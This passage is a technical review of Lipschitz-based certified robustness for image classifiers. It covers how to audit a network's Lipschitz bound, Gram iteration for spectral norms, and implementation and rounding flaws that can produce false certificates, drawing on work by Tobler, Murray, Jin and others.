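where Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. To make the constraint easier to optimise, they replace σ with σ². For σ below 1, this weakens the guarantee. At σ = 0.5, for example, the true probability drops from 90% to about 74%.

The estimate is not a valid Lipschitz bound, for three reasons:

- Max pooling over overlapping 3×3 windows has a constant of 3 at stride 1 and 2 at stride 2, instead of 1.
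- Multiplying the nodes' constants is wrong when nodes run side by side. If one node receives only "zero" operations, the whole product is zero, even if the signal passes through the other nodes.
- The formula leaves out the concatenation at the end of each cell. If all four nodes copy the cell's input, the cell has a constant of 2, but the formula gives 1. For eight such cells in a row, the true constant is 256.

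These errors matter little for the search's goal of robustness against known attacks. After adversarial training, the network it found was 49.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The network from PC-DARTS, a standard search on which the method builds, was 41.9% accurate under attack, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. The best competing network in the comparison came from another search aimed at robustness and reached 49.1% under attack.

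Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 1.9% for the new network and 0.2% for PC-DARTS. The new network's CRA against such perturbations is therefore at most 1.9%. Limiting the Lipschitz estimate during the search did not make the network robust after ordinary retraining.

### What a search for certified networks would need

A search for certified networks would first need a different set of candidate operations, each with a Lipschitz constant that a program can compute exactly or bound tightly. Orthogonal convolutions, shifts, rearrangements of pixels into channels and ℓ2-norm pooling without overlap qualify. Batch centering can replace batch normalisation. The search can include overlapping max pooling only if it counts the operation's full Lipschitz constant, and it must exclude standard dot-product attention.

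Mixing the candidates in a weighted average can also shrink the signal severely, as in averaged residual blocks. If eight operations preserve length and their outputs are mutually perpendicular, an equal mixture shortens the signal to 35% of its length, and eight such mixtures in a row shorten it to 1/4,096. The large network used in the search would then have tiny margins, and the operations that rank best in it might not be the best for the final network, which has one operation per connection. Choosing a single operation at random for each training step avoids this, because the signal then shrinks only as much as the sampled network's own layers shrink it.

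The search should maximise the margin divided by the Lipschitz bound. The bound alone is a poor objective because rescaling the scores changes it without changing robustness, and the easiest way to lower it is to choose "zero" everywhere. The search could therefore use a loss such as GloRo or EMMA and select networks by their CRA on held-out images at the target radius, since rankings depend on the radius, as the AOL result at 108/255 shows. Each candidate network also needs its own loss settings, since Prach and Lampert raised one architecture's CRA from zero to 61.7% by changing a single parameter.

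Short trial runs could mislead the search. Dong and colleagues trained their mixture for 50 epochs. In the *Recipe* study, regularised dense layers did worse than SLL and sandwich layers at first and overtook them only after about 300 to 600 epochs, so a search based on 50-epoch trials would have rejected the better option. Noise is also a concern, because with 25,000 held-out images and a CRA of 70%, the standard error is about 0.3 points, as large as many of the differences between activations or orthogonal layers. A search would therefore gain more from varying width, depth and the number of dense layers, which have measured effects of several points, than from choosing between similar operations.

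After the search, the designer has to retrain the chosen network and compute its Lipschitz bound afresh from the final weights.

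## Checking the bound of a finished network

Once training ends, the weights no longer change, so a designer can compute the final Lipschitz bound once, with slower and safer methods than training allows. The audit has five steps:

1. List every operation between the stored image and the class scores, as the network runs at inference. Include any resizing or rescaling of the input.
2. Give each operation a proved Lipschitz constant or an upper bound on it. If an operation has neither, the network has no certificate.
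3. Multiply the constants along each path through the network.
4. Where a skip connection rejoins the main path, add the constants of the two paths. For a concatenation, take the square root of the sum of their squares.
5. For each image, divide the margin by √2 times the resulting bound.

### A worked example

An illustrative classifier for 64×64-pixel images has three identical blocks, global average pooling and a final dense layer. The table lists its constants beside those of a redesigned version.

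| Part | Original operation | Constant | Replacement | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values from 0 to 1 | 1 | Unchanged | 1 |
| Each block | Convolution | 1 | Orthogonal convolution | 1 |
| Each block | Batch normalisation | 10 | Batch centering | 1 |
| Each block | ReLU | 1 | MaxMin | 1 |
| Each block | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 2 | 2×2 max pooling, stride 2 | 1 |
| End | 8×8 global average | 1/8 | 8×8 global ℓ2-norm pooling | 1 |
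| End | Dense layer | 1 | Unchanged | 1 |

Each original block has a bound of 1 · 10 · 1 · 2 = 20. Three blocks together have a bound of 20³ = 8,000, which the global average reduces to 1,000. A margin of 5 then certifies a radius of 5/(√2 · 1,000) = 0.0035, about a fortieth of the usual 36/255.

The redesigned network has a bound of 1, so a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.354. The original would need a margin of 500 to certify the same radius. The new modules compute different functions, so the redesigned network has to be trained from scratch, and its margins cannot be predicted from the audit.

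A mistake in one row of the table affects every certificate. If the auditor gives the overlapping max pools a constant of 1 instead of 2, the bound drops to 125 and the radius rises to 0.028, eight times what the proof supports. A skip connection around the first convolution would raise that step's constant from 1 to 2 and the bound to 2,000.

### Rescaled pixels

A radius is measured in the units of the input at which the audit starts. Many programs subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. Subtraction does not change distances, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies them by 4. If the audit of the redesigned network starts after this step, its radius of 0.354 corresponds to 0.088 in the original pixel values, which is below 36/255. If the channels have different standard deviations, the safe factor is 1 divided by the smallest one.

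Resizing also counts toward the bound. Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block doubles every Euclidean distance, because each squared difference now appears four times in the sum.

### Bounding spectral norms from above

The power method approaches a spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 1% too low, the certified radii come out 22% too large. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that approaches the norm from above.

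Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. This norm is never less than the largest singular value. Replacing W by WᵀW squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate the sum. After t replacements, the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original W. For singular values of 1 and 0.9, the bound starts at 1.345 and falls over five replacements to 1.134, 1.046, 1.011, 1.001 and 1.00002. Programs rescale the matrix at each step to avoid overflow and must undo the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound.

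In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while the power method had not converged after 2,000. Gram iteration is slowest for orthogonal matrices, because no singular value dominates. For an orthogonal matrix with 2,048 rows, the bound after 12 steps is still 0.09% too high, which compounds to 6% over 64 layers. With 20 steps, the excess over all 64 layers is about 0.02%.

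Gram iteration needs the layer's whole matrix, whereas the power method only applies the layer to vectors. For a convolution with circular padding, a program can run Gram iteration on the small matrix at each frequency. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends the method to zero padding by repeatedly convolving the kernel with itself.

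The audit must use the same padding as the network. For example, a filter that subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, applied to a row of three pixels, has a spectral norm of 1.73 with circular padding and 1.80 with zero padding. The circular value is therefore not a valid bound for the zero-padded layer.

### Layers that are only nearly orthogonal

An auditor should not enter a Lipschitz constant of 1 just because a layer is orthogonal in theory. In the earlier example, cutting off the exponential series after its squared term gave a matrix that lengthens every vector by 0.8%. Ten such layers in sequence have a bound of 1.08.

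Low-precision numbers have a similar effect. LipNeXt is trained in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. In that format, the entries 0.6 and 0.8 of a rotation matrix become 0.6016 and 0.8008, and the matrix lengthens every vector by 0.16%. Sixty-four of these matrices in a row would lengthen vectors by 10.5%. Brau and colleagues therefore warn that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The remedy is to run Gram iteration on the weights exactly as the deployed network stores them, and to use the result instead of 1.

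### Flaws in a reference implementation

Even a correct method can produce false certificates if the code has errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo and found three flaws:

- **Normalisation.** When rescaling the power method's vector, the code added 10⁻⁹ to its length to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, this addition is larger than the length itself, so the estimated norm comes out too low.
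- **Ties.** When computing the highest score a rival could reach, the code should have left out only the predicted class. It left out every class whose score equalled the top score. If all scores were equal, no rival remained, and the code certified the prediction at any radius. In theory, as Leino and colleagues note, GloRo never certifies a point on a decision boundary.
- **Rounding.** For extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz bound was zero.

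To demonstrate the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues altered the weights of a non-robust MNIST classifier without meaningfully changing its true Lipschitz bound. The code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images the code had certified.

They reported the first two flaws to the developers. The third arises because the certifier uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits.

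### A verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It runs Gram iteration in exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts each entry off after 16 decimal places and adds to the bound an upper limit on the resulting error. It also rounds square roots up. For each pair of classes, it compares the difference between their scores with a separate Lipschitz bound.

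The proof covers the program as well as the method. It guarantees that if the program certifies a list of scores at some radius, no perturbation within that radius changes the predicted class of any input that produces those scores. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, and it assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers.

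Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, and 19 hours for a somewhat larger CIFAR-10 network. Certifying an output then took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified almost as many test images as GloRo's code did, with 95.74% against 95.76% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, and 46.1% against 46.4% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. (These figures include misclassified images.) The flaws therefore made little difference for ordinary test images and honestly trained networks, but they matter when an attacker can supply the weights or the inputs. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for networks in safety-critical use.

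### Rounding errors

Rounding can make a computed radius slightly too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples in the gap between the computed radius and the true one. Their search succeeded more than half the time against random linear classifiers, for which an exact formula gives the radius. That figure includes successes in which rounding also affected the measured length of the perturbation. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

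Subtracting a small safety constant from every radius is unsound because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues could still attack some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up.

Even if the certifier uses exact arithmetic, the network still rounds its own computations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that this rounding stops the network from being Lipschitz. Two almost identical inputs can round to outputs that differ by a fixed step, so the ratio of output distance to input distance has no upper limit, and using a larger Lipschitz bound cannot fix this.

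For the three networks from the Dafny study, running in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then altered the weights so that very large numbers inside the network cancelled out at the end. The altered MNIST network was still 98.3% accurate, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, but 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued, were false.

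Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz bound for exact arithmetic and adds two allowances for rounding. For every rival class, the computed score difference must exceed

L · r + E₀ + E_r,

where L is the Lipschitz bound for that difference and r is the radius. E₀ limits the rounding error at the image itself, and E_r limits it at every input within the radius. A separate check rules out numerical overflow.

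The allowances for rounding error lowered CRA only slightly on most datasets. In 32-bit arithmetic, CRA fell from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST, but from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Running the network a second time in 64-bit arithmetic, to measure the rounding error instead of assuming the worst, raised CRA on CIFAR-10 to 27.5%. A network of the same architecture lost less than a percentage point on handwritten characters, so the size of the network did not cause the large drop on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers being rounded, and CIFAR-10 images, treated as vectors, are about 207 times as long as the radius under test, compared with 35 times for the characters.

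If the network runs entirely in 64-bit arithmetic, the allowances are so small that no certificates are lost. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certifies nothing. Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proved limit on its rounding error, which took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. A proof checker confirmed the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified Python code and covers only dense ReLU networks. The theory does not yet cover residual connections or batch normalisation that runs as a separate layer.

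### Cheap checks

Several quick tests can expose a faulty audit, though none can prove that an audit is right.

A certifier can be tested on cases with known answers. It should give a radius of zero when the two highest scores are equal, and its norm routine should return at least 0.00001 for 0.00001 times the identity matrix. These two tests check for the tie and normalisation errors in GloRo's code. For a trained layer, the power method's estimate should never exceed the constant in the audit.

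**The largest gradient.** At any input, the gradient of the difference between two scores is at most as long as that difference's Lipschitz constant. In the worked example, the bound of 1,000 on the list of scores allows gradients of up to √2 · 1,000 = 1,414, so a single gradient of length 1,500 would prove the audit wrong. If the longest gradient found is 100, the bound for that pair of classes is at most about 14 times the true constant. It may be closer than that, because the search may have missed longer gradients. The search should therefore move towards inputs with longer gradients instead of relying on random inputs.

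The tester should attack each certified image with perturbations slightly smaller than that image's certified radius. If any of them changes the prediction, the certificate is false, provided that the tester measured the perturbation accurately and in the same units as the radius. The cause may be a wrong constant, a coding error or rounding.

The certificates may still be unsound even if every attack fails. Jin and colleagues found that standard attacks miss adversarial examples that lie inside the radius by a tiny amount, for instance in the 13th decimal place. A loose bound can also hide a mistake. If the product bound is 20 times too high and the auditor has left out a factor of 8 for max pooling, the final number is still 2.5 times too high. No attack can then succeed except through rounding. The certificates are true in exact arithmetic, but the audit has not proved them, and the same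 mistake could produce false ones in a network with a tighter bound.

Attack results also give an upper limit on how many more images a tighter bound could certify. On CIFAR-10, Murray's attacks changed the prediction for at least 33.4% of the test images, and the exact-arithmetic check certified 46.1%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, and a tighter bound could add at most those images to the certified ones.
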